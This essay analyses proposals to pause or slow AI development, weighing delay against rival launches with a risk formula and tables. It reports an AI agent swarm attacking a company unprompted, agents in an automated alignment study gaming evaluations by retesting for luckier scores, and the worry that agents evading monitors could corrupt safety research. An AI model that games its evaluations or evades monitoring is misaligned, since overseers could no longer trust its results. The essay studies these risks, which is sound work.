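A halt of several decades would need every country that could build a superintelligence to take part. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarises the book, they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

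### A treaty with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. The treaty they propose has no end date, though Bostrom believes they want a superintelligence to be built eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. They suggest using the time to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could help the world through the transition. In the general formula, the treaty would lower $p$, the yearly chance that a rival launches, and the team would raise $s$, the rate of safety progress.

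Nobody knows how fast such people would work, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the risk at launch is 99% today. Ordinary researchers lower it by 2% of its value each year for 25 years, while the enhanced ones are born, grow up and train. After that it falls by 20% a year. The table compares this with the running example and with a more hopeful version in which the risk falls by 29% a year, enough to halve it in two years. The chance of another catastrophe is 0.2% a year throughout. A rival's AI has a 5% chance of being friendly in the first two columns and 1% in the last.

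| Plan | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 29% a year | 99% risk, falling slowly at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Wait 2 years, 3% yearly chance of a rival | 56% | 71% | 5% |
| Wait 40 years, 3% yearly chance of a rival | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Wait 40 years, 1% yearly chance of a rival | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Wait 40 years, no rival | 92% | 92% | 90% |

A pessimist gains very little from a two-year pause but a great deal from a forty-year halt, even if many countries break the treaty. On these numbers, the long halt is better unless the treaty leaves more than about an 8% yearly chance of a secret launch. Someone who thinks two years would halve the risk should prefer forty years only if that chance is below about 0.7%. People may disagree about how strict a treaty has to be because they disagree about how fast safety research can go.

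Someone who accepts the running example should also want the treaty to end sooner. If the treaty cut the yearly chance of a rival's launch to 1%, it would be best to wait about 15 years, which would give a 76% chance of success, compared with 63% after 40 years.

The enhanced researchers matter, but less than the treaty. Without them, the pessimist's risk would still be 44% after forty years. With no rival, that gives a 52% chance of success, far better than 1%.

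All this counts only humanity's survival, not the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom responds to the book's title that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. If people now alive have forty years left on average, and die at a constant rate, about 63% of them would die during a forty-year halt and 5% during a two-year pause.

### What an extra year or two assumes

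Amodei is alarmed that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, but not to halt training. He also wants outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access to check that companies have done so. He would then like companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and eventually governments everywhere to do the same.

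He thinks the pause that many people asked for in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. In terms of the formula, he is claiming that $s$ is much higher than it was in 2023. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing.

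At the running example's rate, a two-year delay would lower the risk only from 50% to about 40%. If "greatly reduce" means at least halving the risk, safety work has to lower it by at least 29% a year. But at that rate, two years is too short. With the running example's rival, the builders should wait about five years in total, until the risk is 8%, which would give them a 78% chance of success instead of 71% after two years.

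A year or two is the best delay in this model only if some other number changes. Today's risk could be between about 11% and 16%, so that a fairly short pause lowers it to 8%. Or the risk could be 50%, but with about a 12% chance each year that a rival launches. Amodei's optimism about careful building suggests the lower starting risk, while his concern about China suggests the case with a rival.

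Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on what builders and governments do, so it is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats today's risk as fixed, though the formula already allows people to lower it. He adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes that phrase and complains that Amodei never explains why he believes it. Cutting the risk from 50% to 1% in two years would mean reducing it by 86% a year.

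Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anything like this is possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing. In the running example, reducing the risk to 1% takes 37 years, and it takes more than eleven even if the risk falls by 29% a year.

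### Whether AI can do the safety research

A fall of 29% a year is a little over three times the running example's rate of progress. More people could make up some of the difference, but Amodei and Lifland both discuss a faster way, using AI to do alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

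In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model that behaved badly and had five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve it by further training.

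The agents began with a literature survey that other AIs had prepared. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about thirty minutes on a single processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could then read each other's results and repeat the process for up to 48 hours. The evaluator scored each model on three to five tests of the chosen behaviour and combined the scores so that a method had to improve all of them. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to check.

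The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten problems, including a test the agents didn't know about. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an AI that was trying to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on every problem, usually within a working day. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the human researchers 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

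But the comparison is unfair to the people, who had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs many times. Picking the best of some 150 scored methods also favours lucky results. The study's comparison of starting points is more informative. Agents that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so a shortage of good ideas from people may not be what limits this kind of work.

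The check on general abilities was also weaker than it sounds. It could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by around ten points on half of them.

Another experiment more closely resembles the case of a seed AI, in which each model helps to shape a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about sixty hours and more than fifty attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

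These results cover problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and a self-improving AI would keep undergoing such training. They also warn that some dangerous behaviour may have no test yet, or may appear only in work that lasts for days. In those cases, an agent could no longer try hundreds of ideas in a weekend, and alignment might fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

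The agents sometimes cheated as well. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an agent retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that was might corrupt the research that the next model's safety depended on.

How much this would speed up safety depends on how much of the risk comes from measurable failures. Suppose the risk is 50% and half of it comes from such failures. If automated research removes four-fifths of that half in two years, while the other half falls by 10% a year, the total falls to about 25%, the halving that Amodei's proposal needs. If only a fifth of the risk comes from measurable failures, the total falls to about 34%. Yudkowsky once wanted formal proofs to address the rest of the risk, which comes from failures that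 no test would reveal in time.

### What the pauses of 2026 gained

Both companies have slowed some of their work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing the model to a limited group. It also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place.

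Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and that it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and quotes Amodei as saying no security incident had prompted the delay.

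Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend the period.

Lifland has estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies observe these periods throughout the rise to superintelligence. For each waiting period, the low end of the range is the delay in AI fully automating AI research, and the high end is the delay in AI becoming able to do nearly all office work. The last two columns convert the delays into percentage points of risk, starting from a risk of 50%.

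| Measure | Delay | Risk removed at 10% a year | Risk removed at 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | 0.03–0.04 points | 0.1 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | 0.2–0.4 points | 0.7–1.3 points |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | 0.9–2.1 points | 3–7 points |
| An extra year or two | 1–2 years | 5–10 points | 15–25 points |

The six-week delay gains only days because research continued in the meantime, although Lifland suspects his model slightly underestimates the gain. Moving a hundred people to safety work may matter more, since it raises $s$ without any delay. Even the waiting period Amodei wants written into law would provide less than half of the year he considers the minimum.

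Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when the work is good enough and which research counts as safety. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and the blogger believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had full access, but thezvi reports that the companies have been slow to give them the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

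### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Perhaps the most familiar is that the work would continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes that a ban exempts. That would raise $p$, the yearly chance of a rival's launch, and lower $f$, the chance that a rival's AI is friendly. If $p$ doubled to 6% in the running example, the best wait would shrink from nearly eight years to a little over three, and the chance of success would fall from 62% to 54%.

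A leader that pauses alone avoids some of this, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months. Amodei proposes slowing the competitor too, by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and protecting American models against theft and copying. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a pause that includes everyone. Both plans need governments. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A pause that included everyone would meet the objection about relocation, but Amodei also calls a pause undesirable because of AI's benefits and because he thinks people can build it safely. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer matters because,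 in the running example, removing the rival lengthens the best wait to 31 years.

Computing power and better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause in training. Suppose bigger computers multiply the effective computing power behind the best AI by 4.5 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by three. If companies train nothing for two years while both trends continue, the next model could use about 180 times as much effective computing power as the last. Its builders would have had no intermediate models to learn from, so $r$, the risk at launch, might be higher than before the pause. More groups could also afford to launch, which would raise $p$.

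Yudkowsky and Soares would stop this by banning the chips and the research as well. On these numbers, freezing computer size alone would extend a five-year wait for some dangerous capability to only about twelve years, because algorithms would still improve. Banning research on algorithms would delay the capability further, but governments would have to police what people do with ideas and ordinary computers. Bostrom fears that this enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, which would reduce the value of success that the formula fixes at 1. A permanent loss of 5% of that value would cancel nearly half of what the running example gains from a two-year pause, though the loss would seem small to someone who thinks the alternative is a 99% chance of disaster.

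Timing matters even to people who want only one short pause. Bostrom warns that if it comes too early, they may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Judging launch dates only by how they would affect people alive today, he favours a brief pause once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system. $s$ would therefore be low at first and high later. Suppose the world will accept only two years of pausing. Using them now, when $s$ is 10% a year, would lower the risk to about 40%, while using them late, when $s$ is 29% a year, would lower it to 25%.

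But the chance to pause late may never come. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company before any government reacts, and a treaty takes time to negotiate, which is partly why Lifland favors pausing as soon as possible. On these numbers, waiting for the late pause is still better unless the chance of missing it is above 62%. Someone pessimistic about AI companies might well think the chance is that high. An early pause also needn't rule out a late one if people understand why they are pausing.

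A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who is always about to get into cold water. At each launch date, people may decide to wait a little longer. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. In the formula, $t$ would then grow without limit and the chance of success would fall towards zero.

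Fixed review dates would help keep a pause from becoming permanent. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay unless one group controls AI worldwide. Such control is more likely under a strict treaty than under Amodei's plan. If a permanent ban is worth nothing, a two-year pause in the running example is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If the pause would halve the risk, that limit rises to 29%.

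But a permanent ban has some value, because people would go on living under it. To compare it with launching at once, Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with a friendly one. Launching then gives them a longer life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. At a 99% risk it gives them 14 years, so even on his assumptions they would live longer on average if nobody ever launched.
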